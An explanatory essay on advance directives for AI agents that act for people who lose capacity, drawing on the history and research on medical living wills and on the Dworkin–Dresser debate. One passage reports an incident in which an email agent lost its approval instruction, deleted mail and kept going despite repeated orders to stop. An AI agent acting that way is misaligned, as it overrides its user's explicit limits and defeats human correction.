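# Alignment advance directives: recording how an AI system should act for a person who can no longer direct it

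## What an advance directive for an AI system is

An alignment advance directive, or AI directive for short, is a record of how an AI system should act for a person once they can no longer decide for themselves. The person makes it while they can still decide, to prepare for events such as illness, a mental health crisis, absence or death. The idea comes from medicine, where people write down which treatments they would refuse, or name somebody to choose for them, in case they lose the ability to choose. AI directives have no standard form yet.

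Nora is 74 and has early Alzheimer's disease. An AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions for her as well as answering questions, pays her bills, answers her messages and talks to her doctors. She still checks its work. When it paid the gas bill twice, she noticed and had it claim the money back. When it sent her brother a breezy reply to bad news, she told it to leave his messages to her. In three years she probably won't notice either kind of mistake, and the agent will still be running. Should it keep sending $40 a month to a donkey sanctuary while care fees use up her savings? Should it keep hiding her falls from her daughter, as she now insists? And what should it tell a doctor who asks whether she would want to go into hospital?

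Nora is fictional, but companies already sell much of what she uses. Google's Gemini Tasks can phone businesses, book appointments and make purchases for a user, and it has been free in six countries since November 2026 (Steele, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, 2026). *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (Chang, Reig and colleagues, 2025) lists phone calls, bills and appointments among the tasks that people with mild cognitive impairment often struggle with. About a third of people with this condition develop dementia within five years. The researchers showed storyboards of possible AI agents to 16 healthy older adults and to nine pairs, each made up of a person with memory problems and a family caregiver. Participants already in decline suggested that an agent that knew them well could speak up for them when they became less able to do so themselves.

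### Why correction by the user fails

Aligning an assistant means getting it to do what its user actually wants, and consumer products leave much of that work to the user. *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, a Google help page from before the company renamed the product Tasks, describes the user's "active supervision" as the most important protection against risk. The software asks for confirmation before certain actions, such as sending a message, changing data or buying something. Google advises users to check running tasks regularly and warns that they may be unable to stop an unintended action if a scheduled task runs while they are offline.

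Without a capable user, this can fail in two ways. If Nora is unconscious in hospital, she can't answer the request for confirmation and the bill goes unpaid, but somebody will find out when the gas company writes. If she is at home with moderate dementia, she taps "yes" without understanding what she is approving. The record then shows an approved payment, so nobody has any reason to look further. The missed bill is a nuisance, but the uncomprehending approval is more dangerous, and dementia makes it likely.

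Even an expert who knows that an AI system is making a mistake can struggle to stop it, and a person who can no longer direct the system may not notice the mistake at all. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails it would delete and to do nothing until she approved. Her inbox was so large that the software compressed its working memory and lost her instruction, according to her account on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. The agent began running commands to clear out old mail and continued for several minutes despite her repeated orders to stop. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1542*.

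It is sensible to have someone else, such as Nora's daughter, take over correcting the system, and the law offers ways to arrange this. But the daughter has to know what counts as an error, including whether the donkey money is a mistake or the last thing her mother would want cut. Relatives often guess such things wrong. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2025) cite research in which people deciding for a patient misrepresented the patient's wishes in about a third of cases. Of the 15 people in their own study, six could not name anyone they would trust with the role. A new supervisor would therefore also need a standard to check the system against, which only Nora can supply, and she has to do so now, while she is able.

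### An unsettled name

Writers in different fields have proposed similar ideas under different names. In psychiatry, a "digital advance statement" is part of a plan that a patient writes while well for how a chatbot should respond in a relapse; Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) described the plan as a "digital safety plan". *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the Hastings Center Report, uses "artificial intelligence advance directives" for documents in which a patient appoints a chatbot to make medical decisions. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposed an "advance control directive", in which commanders authorise an autonomous weapon's actions beforehand. Devitt explicitly took the model from health care, though the commander has lost no mental ability and needs the directive because the machine acts too fast, or for too long and too monotonously, for a human to follow.

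### Capacity, and two ways of deciding without it

Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. A person may be unable to make a complicated medical choice and still decide well about everyday matters, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. Nora may lose the ability to weigh up the sale of her house years before she loses the ability to say who may visit her in it. Capacity can also come back, for instance when an infection that had confused her clears up. A system that recorded her only as "capable" or "incapable" would be wrong for part of almost any day. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (Medda and Gong, 2026), a design for software agents that coordinate care at home, says that a system must not treat a diagnosis of dementia as a permanent, global loss of agency.

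When a person has lost the capacity to make a decision, someone else must make it for them. A proxy is the human appointed to do so. (The legal term is often "agent", but here that word means software.) The proxy can follow one of two standards. Under substituted judgment, the proxy decides as the person would have decided in the present circumstances if they had capacity. Under best interests, the proxy decides based on what is good for the person now, regardless of what they would have chosen.

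According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the orthodox legal view is that whoever decides for the person should follow a written directive if there is one. If there isn't, they should work out what the person would have chosen from the person's past decisions and values. They should rely on best interests only when there is too little evidence to do that. This order assumes that respecting a person's own choices comes before doing them good, even after the person loses capacity. Philosophers call this claim precedent autonomy.

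The ranking suits permanent unconsciousness, for which the law first developed it, because an unconscious patient has no new wishes that could conflict with the old ones. It is harder to apply to dementia. The Nora who writes the directive (the author) and the Nora of three years later (the present person) are the same human being, but the author may care about donkeys and privacy while the present person cares about the garden and company. Under substituted judgment, the agent keeps paying the sanctuary, while under best interests it may well cancel the donation and hire someone to take her outdoors. If an engineer builds the agent without choosing between these standards, its behavior will still reflect some answer, but the engineer won't know which one.

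### Four things a person can leave behind

What Nora could leave comes in four forms: instructions, an appointed proxy, a statement of values, and data.

Instructions are the most exact. Software can follow "Pay the sanctuary until my savings fall below $20,000," and a daughter can check it. The medical version is the living will, a written statement of the treatments a person wants or refuses. But instructions can become outdated. Pope (2025) writes in *Advance Directives* that living wills completed long before a serious illness have not usually been very helpful, partly because many people change their preferences as their circumstances change.

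A proxy can respond to situations nobody foresaw. Pope considers this the greatest strength of appointing one, and advises people to leave written instructions as guidance for the proxy rather than as binding orders.

A statement of values sits between the two. Nora might write that she would rather be generous than careful, and that she dreads becoming her daughter's full-time job. Pope considers such statements at least as useful as specific treatment wishes. People seem less willing to leave that much room for interpretation when they imagine software as the reader. In workshops described in *Acts of Configuration* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026), 15 volunteers from Singapore discussed an AI agent that would represent them after they lost capacity. Most wanted it only to repeat what they had told it. They feared what the researchers call "interpretive drift", in which the agent starts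 to infer or extend preferences that the person never stated. Such a small group can't establish what people in general want, but the worry is reasonable, because a daughter can interpret "generous" from forty years of knowing her mother and an agent may have much less to go on.

Data differ from the rest because Nora never addressed them to anybody. A model could still predict a good deal about what she would choose from her bank records and old messages. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) discusses a proposal of this kind, the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor (P4), for patients who left no directive. Even an accurate prediction is not a decision she made, though it comes closer to a directive if she agreed beforehand to this use of her data.

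Many people will combine the forms, as medical documents already do. Utah's statutory form, which Counsel Stack reproduces, has room for an appointed agent, priorities and treatment instructions. Anyone who leaves the box for limits blank gives the agent every power over health care that state law allows. That default is tolerable when the agent is a daughter, but it would be reckless for software with access to a bank account. Combining forms also creates conflicts, so Pope recommends stating which document prevails. Nora, for example, wants her daughter as proxy but also wants her falls kept from her daughter, who cannot do the job without knowing about them.

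### Six steps, from writing to ending

Whatever its form, an AI directive goes through six steps: writing, storing, triggering, reading, revoking and ending. Any one of them can fail even if the others succeed.

People cannot complete an advance directive once they are too impaired to understand its nature and effect, so Nora has to write hers soon. The healthy older adults whom Chang and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to start using an agent early because they worried it might raise their chances of dementia. Yet if they declined, they wanted an agent that knew their habits well. An agent introduced after the diagnosis can learn only from the habits of someone who is already forgetful, so they cannot have both. If Nora dictates the directive to the agent itself, it may suggest wording that she accepts just to finish, and afterwards nobody can tell her wishes from its phrasing. Most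 US states bar health professionals involved in a patient's care from witnessing the patient's living will, and a similar rule for the agent and its maker would make sense.

Storing a directive often fails even on paper. Clinicians frequently cannot get at forms that a patient completed elsewhere, and many people do not know that they can update them, as Sim and colleagues note in their study of care planning. In software, an instruction can drop out of working memory, as happened to Yue. Medda and Gong keep consent, authorised contacts and the care plan in a separate record, which the planning model can read but which changes only when a human approves. They ran their design through 18 simulated episodes, involving problems such as a withdrawn consent or an out-of-date record, and it met the requirements in all of them. A planner with no lasting memory met them in only one. The perfect score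 means little, since the same two researchers wrote the requirements and the system. The planner's failure is more informative, because it shows how little a model can be trusted to keep such a record in working memory.

The trigger is the event or finding that brings a directive into force. A living will typically needs two: loss of capacity, and the diagnosis of a condition that the document names. In dementia, decision-making ability declines gradually and inconsistently, which makes it hard to say when a directive should take effect, as an expert explains in Kiplinger's *Your Estate Plan Needs an Advance Directive for Dementia*. If the trigger comes too early, the agent overrules a person who can still choose, and if it comes too late, she may already have spent a year approving invoices for dubious roof repairs. Google's software already accepts conditional instructions, such as proposing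 a new itinerary when a flight is delayed, but no one announces a loss of capacity the way an airline announces a delay. The agent should not make the finding alone from her muddled messages, because it would then be deciding when its own authority grows. Separate triggers for different decisions, starting with large payments and reaching ordinary messages much later, would at least fit the way capacity fades.

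Then a person or program has to decide how the directive applies to the facts. Nora wrote "don't tell my daughter when I fall" when a fall meant a bruise, so it is unclear whether the instruction covers a broken hip. The facts also need interpreting. Medda and Gong give the example of a medication device that has recorded no dose, which does not establish that the patient missed one. An agent that assumes so could apply a clear instruction to something that never happened.

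An author can easily revoke a directive while they have capacity. Guidance from Eastern Health, an Australian health service, gives the most weight to what a person says now, even where it differs from their directive. Revoking becomes much harder once the author loses capacity. Suppose Nora, well into the illness, snaps that she never liked donkeys and wants the payments stopped. She may have changed her mind, or she may be having a bad afternoon. Some authors will want to rule out such reversals in advance with a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, which is meant to hold even if the person later objects. A fraudster could also email the agent to say that Nora has changed her mind. Medda and Gong guard against this by letting no free text alter permissions, which would also stop Nora's own outburst from having any direct effect. In their design, a concern that she or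 a carer reports can open a review, so the effect of her objection depends on the person who handles it.

An AI directive should also end when the person regains capacity or dies. The participants in *Acts of Configuration* wanted an agent that develops while they have capacity, stays fixed once they lose it, and withdraws when its job is done. Someone has to set up these behaviors. Without a defined end, Nora's agent could keep replying to her friends after she dies. It could also stop too soon. When Google's agent still required a paid subscription, cancelling the subscription paused every schedule. If Nora's card expired during her illness, her agent might similarly stop paying her gas bill.

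## The living will in medicine and how well it has worked

AI directives have no track record, but people have been signing living wills for about fifty years. Researchers have studied whether signers know what they will want, whether hospitals can find the document, and whether it changes treatment. The results are mostly disappointing. Software could fix some of the problems behind these results, but others would also affect AI directives, and a few would do more damage there.

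### From a proposal to a federal law

Luis Kutner, a Chicago lawyer, proposed the living will in a law journal in 1969. By then, doctors could keep alive patients who had no prospect of waking up and could no longer refuse treatment. Kutner wanted people to sign their refusal in advance. He compared the arrangement to a revocable trust, with the patient entrusting their body to the doctor and hospital on stated terms.

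The idea spread after Karen Ann Quinlan, who was 21, stopped breathing in 1975 and never regained consciousness. Her doctors would not take her off the ventilator, but in 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that her father, as her guardian, could have it removed. Later that year California passed the Natural Death Act, the first state law to give living wills legal force. Under that law, a directive bound the doctor only if the patient signed it at least 14 days after a terminal diagnosis, and it expired after five years.

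Nancy Cruzan was 25 when a car crash in 1983 left her permanently unconscious. Her parents wanted to stop the tube feeding, but Missouri's highest court required clear and convincing evidence that she would have refused it herself. The US Supreme Court held in 1990 that a state may require such evidence. The ruling gave people a reason to put their wishes in writing. The same year, Congress passed the Patient Self-Determination Act, which requires hospitals and nursing homes that take federal money to tell patients about advance directives.

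### Five conditions

Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, argued that this policy had failed and that redesigning the forms would not fix it. They set aside philosophical objections and accepted, for the sake of argument, that a patient's earlier wishes should govern later care. For living wills to achieve that, they argued, people must have one, decide what treatment they would want, and state it accurately and clearly. The document must then reach whoever makes the decisions, and those people must understand and follow it.

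All five conditions must hold at once, so it is hard to answer the argument by improving only one. If each held for 70 percent of people, independently of the others, all five would hold for only about 17 percent.

Fagerlin and Schneider were criticizing the public policy of getting everyone to sign a living will. They could imagine recommending one to a patient whose illness is clear, whose crisis is close and whose wishes are specific and strong. They also did not object to appointing a proxy.

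### Completing one

Roughly 18 percent of Americans had a living will when Fagerlin and Schneider wrote. Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Approximately one in three US adults completes any type of advance directive*, later pooled 150 studies covering 795,909 people and found that 36.7 percent had any kind of directive. The share with a living will was 29.3 percent, according to Penn Medicine's *Two out of three US adults have not completed an advance directive*. Among people over 65, 45.6 percent had a directive of any kind, according to KFF Health News' *Many Still Sidestep End-Of-Life Care Planning, Study Finds*. Rates elsewhere can be far lower. *Determinants of advance-directive completion for end-of-life preparedness among older Korean adults* reports 11.1 percent.

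Ignorance only partly explains why many people don't have a living will. In a study of dialysis patients that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, every participant thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35 percent had one. *Attitudes towards advance care planning amongst community-based older people in England* found that older people there also liked the idea but generally did not act on it. Many people would rather leave the decisions to others. In two large studies of hospital patients, 71 and 78 percent wanted their family and doctor to make the final decision about resuscitation, even if that meant overriding their own stated preference.

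However, counting all adults overstates the gap, because most don't need a living will yet. *Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death* (Silveira et al., 2010) used a survey about 3,746 people who had died at 60 or older. About three in ten had faced a treatment decision near the end of life and lacked the capacity to make it. Of those, 67.6 percent had a directive. The first condition therefore holds much more often among people who come to need a directive than among the general public.

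An app could make the form quicker to fill in, and Nora's agent could bring it up every month until she gave in. That would help people who procrastinate, but not those who have thought about it and prefer to leave things to their family, and it would be wrong to keep pressing them. Having no instructions is a bigger problem with software, though, because a hospital will phone Nora's daughter if Nora writes nothing, while an agent that already pays her bills will carry on under whatever settings it has.

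### Predicting one's own wishes

Anyone who fills in a living will has to choose treatments for an illness they may never have had. Fagerlin and Schneider describe an experiment in which 201 elderly people considered the same medical intervention under different descriptions. Twelve percent chose it when the description was negative, 18 percent when the wording came from an advance directive already in use, and 30 percent when the description was positive. More than three quarters changed their minds at least once.

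Preferences also change over time. In a pooled analysis of 11 studies, cited by Fagerlin and Schneider, 71 percent of preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same, and the rest changed over periods as short as two years. In another study, patients wanted less life-sustaining treatment after a hospital stay, but three to six months later their wishes had almost returned to what they were before it.

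Dutch researchers reached a very different result. For *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (2018), Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues sent questionnaires to 5,726 people with advance directives over six years. Among those who had recently been through an event such as an illness or a death in the family, about 97 to 98 percent said their preferences had stayed the same or grown stronger. The researchers concluded that their findings largely contradict the criticism of living wills.

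The study by van Wijmen and colleagues is limited evidence about whether people's views change, because it asked people if their views had changed instead of comparing their old answers with their new ones. According to research that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, people have trouble noticing such changes in themselves. The respondents also belonged to two associations, one campaigning for a self-chosen death and the other a Christian patients' group opposed to euthanasia. Living wills may best suit people with such firm convictions. Such people are also rare, since only 7 percent of the Dutch population has a directive.

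*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), the most recent review, found less stability. It covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients, and in ten of the studies at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at some point. Among the better studies, each additional time researchers asked was associated with a rise of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who changed. Some of that rise occurs because patients who are asked more often have more chances to give a different answer, and some differences will come from a bad day or a misread question. The review is good evidence that a single answer is unreliable, but it can't show how many of the changes were real changes of mind.

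Some wishes may be steadier than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports that the importance frail older people gave to extending life was stable over 24 weeks in 61 percent of them. The importance they gave to being comfortable was stable in 86 percent, and to remaining independent in about the same share. These differences seem to favor recording values instead of treatments, but the case for values can't rest on stability alone, because Murali and colleagues found that broad goals changed about as often as specific preferences.

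Almost all this evidence concerns medical care near death, and *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* notes that most of the research on older people covers white adults living at home in North America or Europe. It is unclear how far the evidence applies to the other things Nora's agent does. She has never had to choose whether to go on a ventilator, but she has been giving money away for decades and probably knows what she wants to do with it. But Fagerlin and Schneider also cite studies in which people mispredicted how much they would buy at the grocery store and how much they would enjoy an ice cream.

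Software would make it easy to revise a directive, which few people do now. Between 6 and 10 percent of the Dutch right-to-die members who had been through a life event altered or replaced their directive in any 18-month period. Nora's agent could ask her about hers every month and after every hospital stay. But if she resembles the patients in the hospital study, she will want less treatment in the week she comes home than she will in the spring. If she lost capacity before answering again, her answer from that week would become her standing instruction. The agent could keep all her answers and show them to her proxy, so that nobody mistakes the last one for a settled view, but it couldn't tell the proxy which one should count. The experiment with the 201 elderly people also suggests that whoever words the agent's questions would have a good deal of influence over her answers.

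### Putting the wishes into words

Schneider urged doctors and lawyers to ask their patients and clients what their living wills said, as he had done himself. The most common answer, in full, was "It says I don't want to be a vegetable."

Fagerlin and Schneider describe three generations of living will forms. The earliest expressed general desires in general terms, which gave doctors little to act on. Drafters then wrote detailed questionnaires, with more questions than patients could understand. The third attempt was the "values history", a statement of the patient's values from which a reader should infer the answers to specific questions. Fagerlin and Schneider thought these produced mainly platitudes. In their view, making a form more precise always makes it less broad, and vice versa.

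Property wills work better than living wills, partly because most people have little property and few plausible heirs. Lawyers also write and interpret property wills, using phrases whose meaning courts have settled over centuries. If the wording still fails, the court applies a default rule. Living wills lack these supports, and AI directives are even less settled, because nobody has yet established what an instruction like "pay my usual bills" covers.

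Software could do better than a paper form here because it can ask a follow-up question, while a form only records the first answer. In *Advance Care Planning (ACP) vs. Advance Serious Illness Preparations and Planning (ASIPP)* (2020), a physician recalls a fit older woman who declared that she would never want to be on machines. When the physician asked whether she would accept them for a while if she had a chance of getting back to normal, her look of determination gave way to something close to panic.

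Nora's agent could ask her questions like that at any hour, and it could point out when two of her instructions conflict, as instructions in patients' living wills sometimes do. But to write a good rule, Nora would still have to decide what she wants, imagine every situation in which the rule might apply, and find words that cover those situations and no others. Legislators can't do this completely, and Nora couldn't either, though the agent's questions would make it easier.

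### Finding the document

Lawyers draw up about half of all living wills, and 62 percent of patients never give theirs to their doctor, according to figures that Fagerlin and Schneider collected. Researchers checked the hospital charts of 182 patients who had completed a directive before admission. Only 26 percent of the charts recorded the directive accurately, and 16 percent contained the form itself. In another study, 35 percent of nursing home patients who moved to a hospital arrived with their living will.

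These studies date from the 1990s, and electronic records have since made the problem easier. Fagerlin and Schneider already thought it the easiest of the five to fix, though at a cost they considered unjustifiable. For an AI directive the cost is small, because the agent and the directive can sit in the same system. Some legal records are still hard to reach. In Colorado, one kind of health care proxy exists only in county files, and anyone checking for one must send an open-records request to all 63 county clerks, according to Colorado Lawyer's *Doing Away with Dogmatic Medical Directives* (2022).

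A database can quickly return a directive that is no longer in force, because a patient in Colorado can revoke one at any time, aloud and without telling anyone who holds a copy. Software can prevent this only if someone records the revocation in it, so Nora needs one place where she, or someone who hears her revoke the directive, can do that.

### Reading it and acting on it

A living will may not help relatives predict what a patient would want. In a randomized trial that Fagerlin and Schneider describe, spouses and children who consulted the document predicted no better than those who never saw it. Family doctors did not improve either, but emergency room doctors, who did not know the patients, did. That result is mildly encouraging for software, since a newly installed agent does not know the person either. The document may add less to what an agent already has after handling Nora's affairs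 for years.

The other difficulty is deciding when a directive applies. In one study, doctors and families did not treat directives as applicable until the patient seemed "absolutely, hopelessly ill", and by then further treatment looked pointless with or without a directive. This is partly because prognosis is uncertain. On the day before patients with heart failure die, their median estimated chance of living another six months is still 50 percent. A program that monitored Nora's medical data could raise the question earlier, but it would face the same uncertainty, and a fixed threshold would hide that uncertainty without reducing it.

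The best-known attempt to make hospitals respond to patients' wishes was SUPPORT, a trial at five American teaching hospitals that Connors, Dawson and colleagues reported in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (1995). They first observed 4,301 people with life-threatening illnesses. Only 47 percent of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation. The researchers then assigned another 4,804 patients to usual care or an intervention, according to their doctors' specialty group. In the intervention group, doctors received estimates of each patient's chances of survival, and a specially trained nurse met repeatedly with the patient, the family and the staff to learn what the patient wanted and help them plan.

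The intervention did not improve any of the outcomes measured. Forty percent of patients in the intervention group discussed resuscitation with their doctor, compared with 37 percent in the control group. Doctors did not write do-not-resuscitate orders any earlier, patients spent about as long in intensive care before death, and reported pain was, if anything, slightly worse.

Because the intervention barely raised the number of conversations, the trial can't show whether knowing a patient's wishes would have changed the treatment. It does show that a hospital can receive forecasts and a dedicated nurse without changing its practice. In *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* (2000), Lynn, DeVries and colleagues examined ten explanations, including that staff found the nurses too easy to ignore and that the intervention was too polite, and judged each one inadequate. They left for separate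 discussion an eleventh explanation, that improving individual decisions was the wrong way to improve dying patients' experience.

An assistant that reminded doctors of Nora's wishes would do the SUPPORT nurse's job for less money, but there is little reason to expect it to succeed more often. This comparison doesn't apply to an agent that acts directly, because it doesn't have to persuade anyone.

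Later figures are more favorable to living wills. In the survey that Silveira and colleagues used, 83 percent of people who had asked for limited care received it, and 97 percent of those who had asked for comfort care received that. Only ten people had asked for all possible care, and five of them got it. The figures rely on relatives' memories after the death. They also can't separate the document's effect from that of a patient's known attitudes, since someone who dreads intensive care may both sign a living will and tell the family. Still, they suggest that living wills sometimes work, at least for people who want less treatment.

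### From forms to conversations

After these failures, many supporters of living wills put their hopes in the discussion around the form instead. *Advance care planning and advance directives* (Sedini, Biotto and colleagues, 2021) defines advance care planning as multiple conversations with a health professional, which may or may not end in a written directive. Patients and doctors had often talked little about directives. Over six years, 58 percent of the Dutch right-to-die members never discussed their directive with their family doctor. When researchers taped American doctors discussing directives with patients, the median conversation lasted 5.6 minutes, and the doctor spoke for 3.9 of them.

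Better conversations have not clearly led to better care. Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021), in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*, list eight steps that must all succeed for planning to work. Several repeat Fagerlin and Schneider's conditions, but others are new, such as the requirement that health systems commit resources to the care patients have chosen. Morrison and colleagues cite a review of 80 earlier reviews that found no evidence that planning made care more likely to match patients' goals. They also cite five large randomized trials with about 15,000 participants in total, mostly nursing home residents. None found meaningful differences from usual care in patients' quality of life, use of health care or the match between care and goals.

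Defenders reply that the problem is poor execution. *The development and feasibility study of Multidisciplinary Timely Undertaken Advance Care Planning* (2022) argues that clinicians could overcome the failures by helping to document the context of a patient's wishes as well as the wishes themselves. A recent nursing review, *Advances in End-of-Life Care in Canada* (2026), credits planning with bringing care closer to patients' priorities, but it cites guidance from the Canadian Nurses Association rather than a trial. Families may also benefit. In one study that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, living wills reduced stress among relatives who had recently withdrawn life support. Fagerlin and Schneider were unimpressed, because the confidence people gain from a living will seems unrelated to whether anyone understands their wishes better.

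If patients' goals change as often as Murali and colleagues report, the trials may also be judging care against outdated goals, and care that matches last year's conversation could be the wrong care. Murali and colleagues therefore want planning to prepare patients and families for decisions at the time they arise. Morrison and colleagues give nearly the same advice. They recommend appointing a trusted proxy early and focusing on the conversation between proxy and clinician when there is a real decision to make. The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, and when critics and defenders debated on the GeriPal podcast, the hosts were surprised by how much they agreed on.

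For Nora, this favors having the agent inform her daughter rather than decide in her daughter's place. It could show the daughter what Nora wrote, when she wrote it, and how her answers varied. This advice is less useful for someone who has no such relative.

### Instructions that nobody questions

Colorado's laws on living wills and resuscitation orders contain the phrase "shall comply". A lawyer writing in Colorado Lawyer used to sell clients a 40-page plan for every medical contingency and now gives them a single page with their proxies' contact details. One of the lawyer's objections to directives is that they give conclusions without explanations, and the people who carry them out can't ask them questions.

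In practice, clinicians supply much of the judgment that the documents lack. In one study, doctors considered a patient who had a directive listing specific treatments, had named a proxy and had already discussed it with a physician. All the doctors were willing to withhold resuscitation and 80 percent would withhold antibiotics, but only 13 percent would withhold pain medication. Patients can find this use of judgment infuriating, and it is one reason living wills have so little effect, but it also stops some bad instructions from doing harm. For example, a doctor might well have hesitated to follow the instructions of the woman who never wanted machines.

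Morrison and colleagues describe how staff in overwhelmed hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic lost some of that hesitation and made treatment decisions from written documents without talking to patients or their proxies. An AI agent could work that way every day. It would find the directive at once and apply it consistently, including the instructions that Nora misunderstood, gave on a bad afternoon or never got round to changing. Mistakes in the directive would therefore be more likely to take effect than the same mistakes in a living will, which often goes unread.

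The Colorado lawyer would add a clause to every directive statute making directives purely advisory, to be interpreted in light of present circumstances. An engineer could build something similar by having the agent consult a named person before it acts on an old instruction. But that person could then overrule the instruction. If the agent has to ask Nora's daughter every month about the $40 for the donkeys, she will eventually say no because of the care bills.

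## When the present person objects to the recorded wish

Sometimes people challenge their own old instructions. Philosophers and courts have mostly discussed this where a life is at stake: a woman with dementia seems happy in a condition she once wanted to avoid by any means, or refuses a death she once asked for. Nora's protests will usually concern smaller things, but the same arguments apply. The disagreement is over whether a protest cancels the old instruction, shows that it no longer fits, or is only distress to be soothed.

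### Margo

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met a woman with Alzheimer's disease called Margo. She painted the same picture every day, read a mystery novel in what looked like random order and did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik described her as "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known. *Advance Directives: The Principle of Determining Authenticity* (Carter, 2022) recounts how the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the story in his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while well, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. Now she needs such treatment, and her doctors must decide whether to let her die.

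Dworkin thought the directive should stand. His argument begins with why we should respect healthy people's choices even when those choices are bad for them. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) rejected the popular answer that people usually know their own interests best, because we also let people do things that they themselves think are bad for them. Many smokers wish they didn't smoke, and a patient may give up a treatment so that somebody else can have it. Dworkin concluded that autonomy protects people's ability to shape a whole life around their own character and convictions, which he called the integrity view.

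On the integrity view, a person with serious dementia has no right to have their present choices respected simply as choices, because they can no longer direct their life. The right depends on their overall ability to do so. Someone with mild dementia whose choices are fairly stable and in keeping with their earlier life still has this ability, but someone whose demands keep contradicting each other does not, however firmly they make each one. An occasional lucid day does not restore the right. The person had this ability when they wrote the directive, so the directive holds unless they changed it while still capable.

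Dworkin argued that an old decision can override a present wish. He described a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he is competent when he begs, doctors should give him the blood, because he has changed his mind. But the accident that made him need blood may also have deranged him, and he may later recover his reason and be appalled to learn he received it. In that case, Dworkin argued, a transfusion would violate his autonomy even though he is asking for it.

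One could object that only the later regret matters here. Dworkin answered with another variation, in which a man of sound mind begs for blood. Dworkin thought the man should get it, even if everyone is sure he will be appalled tomorrow. The two cases differ in whether the man had capacity when he asked.

The example is persuasive partly because the man recovers and can tell the doctors whether they did the right thing, as a patient can after a mental health crisis. A person who wrote a directive before developing dementia does not recover to give that judgment. The example applies to Margo only if the right to autonomy belongs to a life as a whole, which Dworkin's critics dispute.

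Dworkin accepted the harsh consequence that if a patient with serious dementia pleads for treatment they refused in advance, respect for their autonomy requires denying it. He allowed that people might be unable to bring themselves to do this, or might have other good reasons to give in, but he held that giving in would still violate the patient's autonomy.

Dworkin also denied that it would be bad for Margo to die while she is enjoying herself. He divided a person's interests into two kinds. Experiential interests are in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests are in having the things one values come about, whether or not one is there to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sailor who cared about his wooden boat, which it makes sense to preserve for his sake even after he dies. Margo's wish to avoid a life with dementia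 was a critical interest, and on Dworkin's account it is still hers because she never revised it. He therefore thought that her good and her autonomy both counted against the treatment.

### What the present person still has

Whoever decides for Margo can only affect her life from now on. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser made this point about incapable patients in 1986, years before Dworkin wrote about Margo. She argued that it may be sad that a person's past interests went unfulfilled, but no decision today can repair that. Her 1995 reply to Dworkin, *Dworkin on Dementia*, argued that directives to hasten death should sometimes give way when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

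The example of the sailor's boat is a good answer to the claim that nobody can serve past interests in the present. But Dresser is right about a large class of instructions, and Dworkin agreed, since he thought that an interest in an experience lapses once the experience stops giving pleasure. Suppose Nora writes "take me to the Thursday concerts" because she loves the music, and three years later the noise frightens her. Dworkin would have her agent cancel the tickets. If she wrote it because she had promised to support the orchestra, he might have the agent keep them. The instruction is the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell which case applies unless Nora records her reason.

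In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) accepted most of Dworkin's framework but disputed the premise that people like Margo can no longer form critical interests. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to organize a family lunch but still care deeply about her family. Jaworska thought this capacity to value was what mattered, and that other people should help with the organizing.

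Carter summarizes three marks by which Jaworska distinguished valuing something from only wanting it. A person who values something thinks she is right to care about it, ties her sense of her own worth to it, and cares about it apart from any experience it will give her. It is unclear whether Margo valued her painting or only enjoyed it. If she only enjoyed it, this argument gives no reason to save her. Jaworska has since argued, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a patient's interest in survival can take priority even if she has lost the capacity to value, because a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life.

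Carter considers a reply Dworkin could make, which is that nobody would treat values announced on a hallucinogenic drug as really the person's own if they clashed with everything the person believed before, and dementia alters the mind too. Carter rejects this reply because it measures authenticity by how well a person's values fit into one coherent life story. Illness and family tragedy disrupt most people's stories, and healthy people also outgrow things they once thought essential to who they were. Carter would ask what the patient genuinely prefers given her current settled dispositions, and would overrule Margo's directive if a painless treatment could save her. The drug comparison is also weak because a drug wears off and the person can then disown what they said, whereas Margo has no normal state to return to.

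Others require even less of the present person before their choices deserve respect. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin holds that controlling one's own experience by making choices is worth protecting even if the choices express no deeper values. *Advance decisions in dementia* argues that people with dementia keep some right to present autonomy because of the "sense of liberty" it gives them. These arguments look weak against a carefully considered refusal of treatment, but they are stronger for choices such as what to wear or whom to have tea with, where much of the benefit comes from choosing for oneself.

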